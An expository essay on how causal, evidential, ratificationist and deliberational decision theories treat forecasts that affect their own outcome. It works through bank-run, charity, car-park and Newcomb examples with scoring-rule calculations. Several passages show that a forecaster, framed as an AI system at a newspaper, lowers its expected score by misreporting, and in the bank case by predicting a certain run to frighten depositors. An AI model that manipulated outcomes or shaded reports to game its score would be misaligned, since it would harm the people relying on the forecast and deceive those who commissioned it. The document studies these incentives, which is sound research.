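# What causal, evidential, ratificationist and deliberational decision theories tell a forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome

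## What it means for a forecast to change its own target

A self-affecting forecast changes the chance of the event it describes. Warnings of bank runs, election forecasts and traffic predictions can all do this, because people act on them. Economists and sociologists have studied such forecasts since the 1920s, and for most of that time they asked whether an accurate one is possible. A more recent question is which forecast to make when the forecaster is rewarded for accuracy and her forecast affects the outcome. This is a problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and four theories bear on it: causal, evidential, ratificationist and deliberational decision theory.

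### A forecast of a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. Depositors use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. A high number frightens them into withdrawing, which makes the run more likely.

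The probability that the forecaster states is the report, p. The feedback map, f, is the function that gives the chance f(p) of the event when the report is p. For the bank, Oesterheld and colleagues choose

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A few values, worked out from the formula, show how the bank responds:

| Report p | Resulting chance f(p) | Error of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | too low by 0.081 |
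| 0.1 | 0.100 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | too high by 0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | too low by 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | none |
| 1 | 0.946 | too high by 0.054 |

A forecast p is a fixed point of the map if it is accurate once made, so that f(p) = p. Subtracting p from the formula for f(p) gives −1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the bank has exactly three accurate forecasts. With the same books, the bank has a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper prints 10%, because readers stay calm, and a 90% chance if it prints 90%, because readers are alarmed.

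Oesterheld and colleagues describe this map as monotonic, meaning that a higher report never lowers the chance. That holds except for reports below about 0.007, where the curve dips by roughly one part in ten thousand, but nothing in the example depends on the dip. More importantly, they assume that the forecaster knows f and that whoever commissions the forecast does not. The forecaster can still be unsure of other things, such as the mood of the markets that week, because f(p) can be an average over those unknowns.

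### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

Someone who commissions a forecast usually wants to know the forecaster's credence, her degree of belief from 0 to 1 that the event will happen. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the right payment scheme makes it best for her to report that credence.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is q = 0.3. Nothing she publishes will move a cloud. She pays a penalty equal to the squared error of her report, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. This penalty is the Brier loss, which takes its name from Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Its expected value is

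q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

and lower is better. An honest report of 0.3 costs her 0.21 on average. A report of 0.1 or of 0.5 costs 0.25, and a flat denial of rain costs 0.30. The squares are essential here. If she paid the plain distance between report and outcome, the honest report would cost her 0.42 on average and the flat denial only 0.30, so she would do best to rule out rain altogether.

Multiplying out the expected Brier loss and regrouping the terms gives

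(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the report is, and it is zero only when p = q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. It is highest, at 0.25, when the event has a probability of 0.5, and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The rain forecaster cannot affect the second term, so she can only reduce the first, which she does by reporting what she believes.

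A strictly proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that, when the report does not affect the outcome, only reporting the true probability maximizes the expected score. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of reporting p when the true probability is q. The rule is strictly proper if S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q. Two examples are the negative of the Brier loss and the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

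The proviso about influence carries the whole proof. Once q = f(p), the expected Brier loss becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

and the second term now moves with the report. A forecaster can lower her loss by being more accurate, and she can also lower it by making the event more predictable. The inequality that defines a strictly proper rule compares two reports against one and the same chance q. A forecaster with influence has to compare S(p, f(p)) with S(p′, f(p′)), two reports against two different chances, and the inequality does not cover that comparison.

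In the bank example, the forecaster gets a better expected Brier score by understating the risk of a run, even though the score is meant to reward honesty. If the newspaper prints 0.1, the chance of a run is 0.1, so the forecast is accurate and its expected loss is 0.09. If the newspaper prints 0.05 instead, the chance of a run falls to about 0.085. The forecast is then off by about 0.035, which adds roughly 0.001 to the expected loss. But a run is also less likely and so easier to predict, which brings the total down to about 0.079.

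### Fixed points as the standard of honesty

Unlike in the rain case, the forecaster in the bank case has no single credence to report, because her credence depends on what she is about to say. It is therefore unclear what honesty requires of her. If the chance was 0.3 before anyone published a forecast, publishing 0.3 would lower it to 0.246. She knows the map, so she would be publishing a figure that she expects to be wrong by the time anyone reads it. She still believes the number after publishing it only if it is a fixed point, so Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points, or reports very close to them, as their standard of honesty.

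They argue for the standard from the reader's point of view. If nothing limits the gap between p and f(p), the real chance of the event could be far above or below the published one, and a reader could conclude nothing useful from the report. If the gap is small, she can use the report to plan.

Accuracy after publication is a minimum requirement. As Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge, it does not determine which of several fixed points to choose. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate for the bank, but its depositors have good reason to prefer the first. One might want a forecaster that picks good fixed points over bad ones or, if the forecaster is a very capable AI system, one that ignores its influence on the world.

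### When an accurate report exists

Some feedback maps have no fixed point. A map is guaranteed to have one if it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the report never makes the chance jump. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why with a drawing of a square. The report runs from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis, the resulting chance runs from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis, and the two are equal along the diagonal. A line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal somewhere. The bank's curve starts above the diagonal, at 0.081, and ends below it, at 0.946, so it must cross. When the forecast is a single number, this is the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts that spread probability over three or more outcomes.

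If the chance of an outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that matches the chance it produces. For example, a traffic service might publish the chance of a jam on a certain road. If the report is below 0.5, drivers take the road and the chance of a jam is 0.8. If the report is 0.5 or more, they go elsewhere and the chance is 0.2. Every report below 0.5 is too low and every other report is too high, so no public forecast can be accurate, however much the service knows. An accurate forecast can exist in this example if drivers have different thresholds, so that the chance falls linearly from 0.8 at a report of 0.4 to 0.2 at a report of 0.6. A report of 0.5 is then accurate.

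If the jump is reversed, so that the chance is 0.2 for reports below 0.5 and 0.8 for the others, both 0.2 and 0.8 are fixed points. Continuity guarantees that some accurate report exists, but a discontinuous map can have one too.

A stronger condition guarantees that the fixed point is unique. The map must shrink distances, so that the chances resulting from any two reports differ by at most a constant fraction, less than 1, of the difference between the reports. For a smooth map, this amounts to a slope that stays below 1 in size everywhere. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point. There cannot be two, because each would map to itself and the distance between them would not shrink. The bank map fails the condition because its slope exceeds 1 for reports between 0.3 and about 0.77, which allows the curve to cross the diagonal three times. The condition is sufficient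 but not necessary, since the smoothed traffic map has a slope of −3 in its middle stretch and still has only one fixed point.

A second example meets Banach's condition comfortably. In their numerical simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues use straight-line maps of the form f(p) = p* + α(p − p*), where p* is the fixed point and α the slope, which measures how strongly the report pulls the outcome along. Setting p* = 0.7 and α = 0.2 gives

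f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p.

Suppose a published forecast that a charity appeal will reach its target is mildly self-fulfilling, because a more confident forecast encourages donors a little. Each ten percentage points added to the report raise the chance of success by two percentage points, from 0.56 at a report of 0 to 0.76 at a report of 1. The only accurate report is 0.7, which produces a 0.7 chance of success. The forecaster doesn't have to choose between a good and a bad fixed point, so any temptation to misreport must come from the scoring alone.

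### From Morgenstern to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern stated the problem in 1928 in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"). As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he argued that any economic forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it described, and he concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting possible. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty should expect this, and the reasoning never ends. A forecaster who corrects her figure for the public's reaction faces the same regress, because the public will also react to the corrected figure.

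The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies set off a wider debate. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered those who doubted that public predictions could be accurate. They separated private predictions, which nobody else hears, from public ones, which can alter events, and wrote the outcome as a function of the public prediction. If that function is continuous and its values stay within bounds, some public prediction comes true. Herbert Simon reached the same result that year for election forecasts, where voters may switch to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect).

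Readers have often mistaken the theorem for a claim about trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who thought that a correct public prediction was possible so long as successive revisions, each allowing for the reaction to the one before, converged on some value. The theorem establishes that an accurate prediction exists whether or not such revisions converge on it. On the bank map, a newspaper that prints 0.3, observes a chance of 0.246, prints that, and continues in the same way will drift down towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.61, it will drift up towards 0.9. A forecast of 0.6 is also accurate, but the newspaper can reach it this way only by starting there.

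Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe her, so an accurate prediction may exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the forecaster knows f, which is a strong assumption for a real newspaper but a natural one for asking what a rational forecaster would do. In richer settings, an accurate prediction may not exist at all. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data. Continuity is an idealisation in Simon's case too, since votes come in whole numbers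 and a vote share therefore moves in steps. This is less of a problem for a forecast of a probability, because the chance of a win can still change smoothly.

Machine learning took up the subject late. Its standard theory assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt dropped that assumption and gave the subject its current name, performative prediction. Their framework distinguishes a model that does best when each model is tested on the data it would produce from a model that does best on the data it has already produced, with those data held fixed. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, list everyday cases, including online house-price estimates, which affect the sale price by shaping buyers' and sellers' expectations.

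A medical forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, discusses models that estimate a patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as predicted. The review cites studies in which self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions directly affected survival. It also describes the opposite effect, in which a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, and the warning prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well. The mortality case shows why accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. When the hospital checks the model's record, a death after care was withdrawn counts in the model's favour, so the record alone cannot show whether the patient would have died anyway or whether the forecast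 contributed to the death.

### Four theories of what to report

A strictly proper scoring rule no longer determines what a forecaster should report when her report affects the outcome, so she has to choose the report as she would any other act. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act with the best expected result conditional on her choosing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Under ratificationism, she may choose only a ratifiable act, one that still looks best on the supposition that she has finally decided on it. Deliberational decision theory is a form of CDT in which she keeps revising her credences about her own act until deliberation gives her no further reason to change them.

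## Deciding whether the forecast causes the outcome or only reveals it

Causal and evidential decision theory both value an act by averaging the value of its outcomes across the ways the world might be, and both recommend the act with the highest average. They differ in the probabilities they use as weights. In most decisions they still recommend the same act, but the difference matters to a forecaster whose report may be a sign of what will happen without causing it.

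### Two ways to weigh the possibilities

Write Cr for an agent's credences, a for an act, and u(a, s) for the value of doing a when the world is in state s. Under EDT, the value of an act is

V(a) = Σ Cr(s | a) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states and Cr(s | a) is her credence in s conditional on her doing a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition of a conditional probability: the probability of the state and the act together, divided by the probability of the act. The definition works only if the act has a probability above zero. An agent who is already certain what she will do therefore has no conditional credences, in this sense, for her other options. To compare them under EDT, she must either keep a little doubt about her own choice or treat conditional credence as basic.

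Under CDT, the value of an act is

U(a) = Σ Cr(k) · u(a, k).

Here the weights do not depend on the act. Each state k is a causal state, a full hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on the available acts. David Lewis, one of the theory's founders, called these states dependency hypotheses. If a causal state fixes only the chance of each outcome, u(a, k) is itself an expected value. The agent cannot influence which causal state holds, so CDT uses her credence in each state without conditioning on her act, even if her choice would be evidence about which state holds.

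CDT gives absurd results if the states are not causal ones. Suppose a cyclist is deciding whether to lock her bicycle and takes "stolen" and "not stolen" as the states. In either state she would be better off without the trouble of locking it, so by CDT's formula she should leave it unlocked. But locking the bicycle affects whether it is stolen. A causal state would be "a thief will pass, and will take the bicycle only if it is unlocked". EDT is less sensitive to the choice of states because it uses her credence in theft conditional on each act, which is lower if she locks the bicycle. A forecaster can easily make the same mistake as the cyclist by treating "run" and "no run" as the states when the report can cause a run.

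### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A highly accurate predictor has already forecast her choice and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. With these commonly used sums, the payoffs are as follows.

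| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Her expected payoff conditional on taking only the closed box is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Her expected payoff conditional on taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the closed box. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

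CDT considers two causal states, one in which the closed box holds the million and one in which it is empty. Let c be the agent's credence that the box holds the million. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of c × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever c is, so CDT recommends taking both. Its defenders point out that the closed box's contents are already fixed and that leaving $1,000 behind cannot add to them. Defenders of EDT reply that people who take one box usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually don't.

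Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment holds that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory but that other cases, described by Arif Ahmed, support evidential decision theory. Kment proposes a theory meant to handle both kinds of case. It values an option by the probability that a good outcome follows in the possible situations where the agent takes that option and everything her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is.

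### The same bank run, published and foreseen

One can tell the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues in two ways, with the same feedback map f in both.

In the published version, the newspaper prints its figure on Friday morning, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw. If the paper prints 0.3, the chance of a run is 0.246 because depositors have seen that figure.

In the foreseen version, the depositors employ analysts who know the forecaster's methods well enough to predict exactly what figure she will print on Friday. The analysts tell the depositors this figure on Thursday, and the depositors act on it. If the predicted figure is m, the chance of a run is f(m) from then on. Nobody acts on Friday's paper. When it prints 0.3, the chance of a run is again 0.246, this time because the analysts foresaw 0.3.

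| | Published | Foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| What depositors act on | the printed figure | an earlier, accurate prediction of it |
| Chance of a run, given that she prints p | f(p) | f(p) |
| Chance of a run if a printer's error changed the figure to p | f(p) | f(m), where m is the figure the analysts predicted |

A record of reports and bank runs is not enough to tell the two versions apart. They differ in what changing the report would do. If a printer's error turned 0.9 into 0.1, it would calm depositors in the published version, but in the foreseen version it would make the paper wrong without affecting depositors.

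Oesterheld and colleagues describe the foreseen case in an appendix. They imagine a causal decision theorist who believes that her report p affects her score causally, while f(p) affects it "only acausally". Roughly, she believes that her choice of p is correlated with the chance of the event but doesn't affect that chance. She can still influence her score by moving her report closer to or further from the chance.

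### When the two theories must agree

In the published version, the forecaster knows how depositors will react to anything she prints. She therefore gives all her credence to one causal state: for every p, printing p produces a run with chance f(p). With only one state to consider, the weight is 1 in both formulas. Under either theory the expected Brier loss of printing p is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

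CDT and EDT then recommend whichever report makes this smallest. That report need not be a fixed point.

The argument does not need to assume a single causal state. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a more general sufficient condition in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). CDT and EDT agree if the agent's credence in each causal state k is the same conditional on every act a as it is unconditionally, so that Cr(k | a) = Cr(k). Replacing Cr(k | a) with Cr(k) in the EDT formula then gives the CDT formula.

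Suppose the forecaster in the published version doesn't know whether the markets are nervous or calm. Each of these two causal states has its own map from reports to chances. If her forecast is no evidence of which state the markets are in, causal and evidential decision theory use the same weights to average the two maps, and f can stand for that average.

The condition fails if the mood also influences what she prints. A nervous market might make her gloomier without her noticing, and a high figure would then be evidence of nerves as well as a cause of withdrawals. EDT would count both connections, while CDT would count only the withdrawals that the figure causes. For the two theories to agree, depositors must read the forecast, and it must give no other evidence about the causal state. The published version, as used here, meets both requirements.

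The foreseen version completely violates Greaves's condition. It has one causal state for each figure m that the analysts might have predicted, and in state m the chance of a run is f(m) whatever the paper prints. Since the analysts are accurate, her credence in state m is 1 conditional on printing m and 0 conditional on printing anything else. Her unconditional credence in state m equals her credence that she will print m.

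When she considers printing p, EDT puts all the weight on the state in which the analysts predicted p. The expected loss is again f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², so EDT recommends the same report in both versions, whereas CDT's recommendation differs between them.

### What causal decision theory recommends when the forecast is foreseen

Let c(m) be the forecaster's credence that she will print m. Because the analysts are accurate, it is also her credence that they predicted m. If they did, the expected loss of printing p is f(m)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(m))p². CDT weights these losses by c(m) and adds them up. The result is

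r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p², where r = Σ c(m) f(m).

This is the expression for a forecaster who cannot affect the weather, with r in place of the chance of rain, and it is smallest when p = r. CDT therefore recommends reporting r, the average of f over the reports she might make, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

The recommendation varies with what she expects of herself, as some worked illustrations on the bank map show.

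| What she expects to print | Report that CDT recommends |
|---|---|
| certainly 0.1 | 0.1 |
| certainly 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0 or 0.6, equally likely | about 0.34 |
| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.5 |

A forecaster who is sure she will print 0.3 concludes that the analysts foresaw this and that the chance of a run is already 0.246. Given that chance, she expects a loss of about 0.188 from printing 0.3 and about 0.185 from printing 0.246, so CDT recommends printing 0.246. If she then becomes sure she will print 0.246, CDT recommends about 0.195 instead.

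The forecaster split between 0.1 and 0.9 is certain that the chance of a run is one of those two values, yet CDT recommends printing 0.5, which she is certain is wrong. The recommendation follows from her present credences. By those credences, printing 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, while printing 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.41, because either forecast has a probability of one half of being badly wrong. But she gave no credence to printing 0.5. If she does print it, the accurate analysts will have foreseen that too, and the chance of a run will have been 0.476.

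The average of f generally differs from f of the average. A forecaster who is certain to print 0.3 and one who is equally likely to print 0 or 0.6 have the same average report, but CDT recommends 0.246 to the first and about 0.34 to the second. The charity appeal from the previous section is simpler because its map, f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, is a straight line. If insiders with an accurate prediction of the forecaster's report had already decided what to give, CDT's recommendation would depend only on the average report she expected to make. An average of 0.3 would give a recommendation of 0.62, and every possible recommendation would lie between 0.56 and 0.76.

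Newcomb's problem does not have this instability. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so the agent's credence about her own choice does not affect the recommendation. In the foreseen bank run, the best report in state m is f(m), which varies with m, so no report is best in every state and the recommendation depends on what she expects to do. Ratificationism and deliberational decision theory each offer a way to stop the recommendation from shifting.

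The disagreement with EDT has the same source as in Newcomb's problem, though. Suppose a forecaster is tempted to print 0.05 instead of 0.1. Her expected loss is lower conditional on printing 0.05, so EDT prefers 0.05 to 0.1. A causal decision theorist would answer that the analysts have already made their prediction. If they predicted 0.1, the chance of a run is 0.1, and shading the report to 0.05 only makes it less accurate. If they predicted 0.05, the chance is about 0.085, and she would do better to print that chance instead. An evidential decision theorist can accept all of this and still point out that forecasters who print 0.05 have lower losses, on average, than those who print 0.1.

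### Embezzlement

Greaves studies the choice of what to believe when accuracy is the only goal, so adopting a credence corresponds to issuing a forecast. In one of her cases, Embezzlement, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled funds. A tribunal will want to consult certain files. Before Charlie read them, the colleague, who is very good at such predictions, predicted how strongly she would believe him guilty. If he predicted a credence of x, there is a chance x that he scrambled the files, replacing each claim in them with its negation if a fair coin landed heads.

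Charlie has now read the files, which assert n separate propositions. If he left the files alone, all n are true. If he scrambled them, each has a probability of 1/2. What credence should she have in his guilt and in each of the n propositions?

Measure her inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors of all n + 1 credences, and treat the colleague's prediction as perfectly accurate. Conditional on her having credence x in his guilt, each proposition in the files is true with probability 1 − x/2. The best credence to have in each is then 1 − x/2, which leaves an expected squared error of (x/2)(1 − x/2). Her total expected inaccuracy is

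(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2),

which simplifies to

n/4 + (1 − x)²(1 − n/4).

If n is below 4, the factor (1 − n/4) is positive, so Charlie minimizes the total by setting x to 1, and EDT recommends full belief in her colleague's guilt. If n is 4, every value of x does equally well. If n is above 4, the factor is negative, so she minimizes the total by making (1 − x)² as large as possible, which means setting x to 0. With ten propositions in the files, being certain of his guilt has an expected inaccuracy of 2.5. Being certain of his innocence has an expected inaccuracy of 1, all of it from that one false belief, because she can then trust the files completely. EDT therefore recommends that she be certain he is innocent, even though she has conclusive evidence that he is guilty.

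CDT does not, because the colleague has already either scrambled the files or left them alone, and nothing Charlie believes now will change that. If her credence that he scrambled them is s, then each proposition in the files has a probability of 1 − s/2, whatever she believes about his guilt. Her credence in his guilt, x, affects only the term (1 − x)², so she should set x to 1 however many propositions there are. Her expectations about what she will believe still matter, but only for her other credences. If she is sure that she will believe him guilty, she should also be sure that he scrambled the files, and should give each proposition in them a credence of 1/2.

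The case also shows that Greaves's condition for agreement is not necessary. When the files contain three propositions, Charlie's belief is still evidence of scrambling, and the condition fails, but both theories recommend believing that the colleague is guilty. CDT continues to recommend that belief past the point where EDT stops, but only because Charlie's state of mind has no effect on the files. If believing the colleague guilty caused the scrambling, there would be a single causal state, and a causal decision theorist who cared only about total accuracy would give up the true belief at the same point as an evidential one.

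### Drawing the difference as a graph

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses such graphs and a set of equations to define EDT and CDT. EDT maximizes E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who actually do a. CDT maximizes E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent do a. He averages over a population of agents, whereas a forecaster averages over her own credences, but the contrast between observing an act and intervening on it is the same.

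To represent an intervention on an act, one deletes the equation that normally determines it and sets the act's value by hand. Everything the act causes may then change, but everything that came before it stays the same. Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the choice to the prediction, because the prediction came first. The two are related through common causes. The agent's decision theory has arrows to both, as do background factors the predictor can use, such as age and education.

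The same method separates the two bank runs. In the published version, an arrow goes from the report to the withdrawals and another from the withdrawals to the run. In the foreseen version, arrows go from the forecaster's way of reasoning to her report and to the analysts' prediction, and the prediction leads to the withdrawals and the run. No path leads from the report to the run. Setting the report by hand therefore changes the chance of a run in the published version but not in the foreseen one.

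Sjölander also uses the graph to ask which theory does better. He objects that philosophers often claim victory for one theory without defining what doing well means. He proposes judging a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow it. Suppose the agents model their situation correctly and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. CDT then does better by this measure if following it instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so a population that follows EDT ends up richer unless the predictor barely responds to the agents' decision theory.

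A causal decision theorist need not regard this as a refutation. Sjölander's measure involves intervening on the agent's theory, which comes before the prediction, while an agent in front of the boxes can intervene only on her choice, which comes after it. She can agree that she would have done better as an evidential decision theorist and still take both boxes. With forecasts, the measure is relevant to whoever designs or appoints the forecaster, because that person acts before the analysts make their prediction.

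Research on performative prediction mostly assumes the published version, in which the forecast affects the outcome, and two recent papers make this assumption explicit. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting these effects by intervention, defines a task as having "outcome performativity" if the outcome depends causally on both the features of the case and the prediction someone makes about it. For a yes-or-no outcome, each pair of case and prediction has its own probability. The feedback map is the function from predictions to probabilities for a fixed case. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds the condition that predictions for other cases don't affect the outcome. Its example is a school that predicts which students are unlikely to graduate and gives them extra help. The foreseen bank run falls outside both definitions because the report there has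 no effect on the outcome.

An experimenter could tell the two bank runs apart by choosing the printed figure at random, with a device the analysts cannot predict. If the frequency of runs still varied with the printed figure, the report would be a cause. Otherwise, the report would have been only a sign.

A graph can also help a forecaster find a question whose answer her forecast does not change. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target forecast-invariant if intervening on the forecast does not change the target's distribution. In the published bank run, the report affects the bank only through withdrawals, so the chance of a run given a particular level of withdrawals is forecast-invariant. The newspaper could therefore print one figure for heavy withdrawals and another for light ones. The paper proves that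 every model compatible with a given causal graph has a correct forecast of the target if and only if the target is forecast-invariant in all of them. The bank run has three accurate unconditional forecasts even though its unconditional chance depends on the forecast. This is consistent with the theorem because in some other models with the same graph, the chance of a run jumps as the forecast changes, and no forecast is accurate.

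Conditional forecasts still leave some incentives to misreport. The newspaper's figures may still influence how many depositors withdraw, and a forecaster scored only on the condition that occurs may prefer the more predictable condition. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that a proper scoring rule can reward an expert for mispredicting when a decision-maker chooses between options based on her predictions.

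### Which feedback causal decision theory ignores

Some procedures for choosing a forecast take the current chance of the event as given and look for the best report for that chance. The newspaper that keeps printing the chance it has just observed works this way. Such a procedure can seem "causal" because it moves from 0.3 to 0.246, just as a causal decision theorist in the foreseen version does if she is sure she will print 0.3.

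The label is wrong in the published version, because a causal decision theorist knows that printing 0.246 would lower the chance of a run to about 0.195, and she includes that effect when she compares reports. A procedure that leaves it out isn't CDT, since it ignores a causal consequence of the act. A causal decision theorist disregards feedback only when she believes that her act doesn't cause it. Oesterheld and colleagues attach the same condition when they connect CDT with reports chosen by holding the chance fixed.

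The difference is easy to see in a mixed case. Suppose that half of the charity appeal's response comes from donors who read the forecast p, and half from insiders who acted earlier on an accurate prediction m of it. The chance of success is then 0.56 + 0.1p + 0.1m. Suppose also that the forecaster is almost certain she will print 0.7. Under EDT she evaluates every report p using 0.56 + 0.2p, because the insiders will have foreseen whatever she prints. Under CDT she treats the insiders' contribution as already settled at about 0.07 and uses 0.63 + 0.1p. If she ignored all feedback, she would use a constant 0.7. All three methods give a chance of 0.70 for a report of 0.7, but for a report of 0.8 they give 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 respectively.

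## Finding the report with the highest expected score

A performatively optimal report has the highest expected score when the report's own effect on the outcome is taken into account. Oesterheld and colleagues take the term from research on performative prediction. If a forecaster cares only about her score, CDT and EDT both recommend such a report when depositors read the forecast. If depositors act on an earlier prediction of the forecast instead, only EDT recommends it.

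### The calculation

With f(p) as the chance of the event, the expected Brier loss of printing p multiplies out to

L(p) = p² + (1 − 2p)f(p).

Its rate of change is

L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the feedback map, the change in the chance per unit change in the report. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the map is smooth, L′(p) is zero there. The best report can also be 0 or 1, where L′(p) need not be zero because the forecaster can go no further. So she finds every report at which L′(p) = 0, works out the loss at each of them and at 0 and 1, and picks the lowest.

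For the charity appeal, f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p and the loss is 0.6p² − 0.92p + 0.56. Setting the derivative, 1.2p − 0.92, to zero gives a best report of about 0.767. The true chance of success is then about 0.713, so the forecaster overstates it by more than five percentage points, even though a report of 0.7 would have been exactly right.

In the next example, the forecast is self-defeating. Suppose a town publishes the chance that a beach car park will fill on Saturday, and a high figure keeps drivers away, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The only accurate report is 0.6. The expected loss is 2p² − 2.3p + 0.9, which is smallest at p = 0.575, where the true chance is about 0.613, so a forecaster who minimises expected loss understates the chance.

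For the bank run, L′(p) is zero at about 0.03, where the loss has a local minimum of 0.078, and again a little above 0.5, where the loss peaks. The loss then falls until p = 1. If the forecaster forecasts a run with certainty (p = 1), the chance of a run is 0.946, so her expected loss is 0.054, lower than at the local minimum.

| | Charity appeal | Car park | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 0.767 | 0.575 | 1 |
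| Chance it produces | 0.713 | 0.613 | 0.946 |
| Expected loss | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| Loss at the accurate reports | 0.210 at 0.7 | 0.240 at 0.6 | 0.090 at 0.1 and 0.9; 0.240 at 0.6 |

Misreporting reduces the forecaster's loss by about 1% or less in the first two examples. In the bank example it reduces her loss by 40%, which she achieves by frightening the depositors as much as she can.

An optimal report can exist even when no report is accurate. In the traffic example from the start, the chance of a jam is 0.8 for reports below 0.5 and 0.2 for all others, so no report matches the chance it produces. A report of 0.5 has the lowest expected loss, 0.25, even though it produces a chance of 0.2. Because the chance of a jam jumps at 0.5, one has to check that point separately, as one checks the endpoints.

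Performative optimality differs from performative stability, which requires a report to have the best expected score when the chance is held fixed at the value that report produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. For the charity appeal, 0.7 is stable and 0.767 is optimal, but neither report has both properties. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes the general point that neither property implies the other. By definition, though, a stable report never has a higher expected score than an optimal one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the optimum to a Stackelberg solution, in which one player moves first and anticipates how the others will respond.

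### The direction of the error

At a fixed point p − f(p) is zero, so the rate of change of the loss reduces to

f′(p)(1 − 2p).

For the charity appeal at 0.7, this is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, so raising the report a little lowers the loss. For the car park at 0.6, it is −0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1, so the forecaster does better by lowering her report.

This is because the expected loss is the sum of two parts that respond differently to a small departure from a fixed point. The squared error, (p − f(p))², rises very little, because the square of a small number is tiny. The unpredictability of the event, f(p)(1 − f(p)), changes roughly in proportion to the departure. If the charity's forecaster moves from 0.70 to 0.71, the chance of success rises to 0.702. Her squared error rises from zero to 0.000064, while the unpredictability falls by 0.0008, more than ten times as much.

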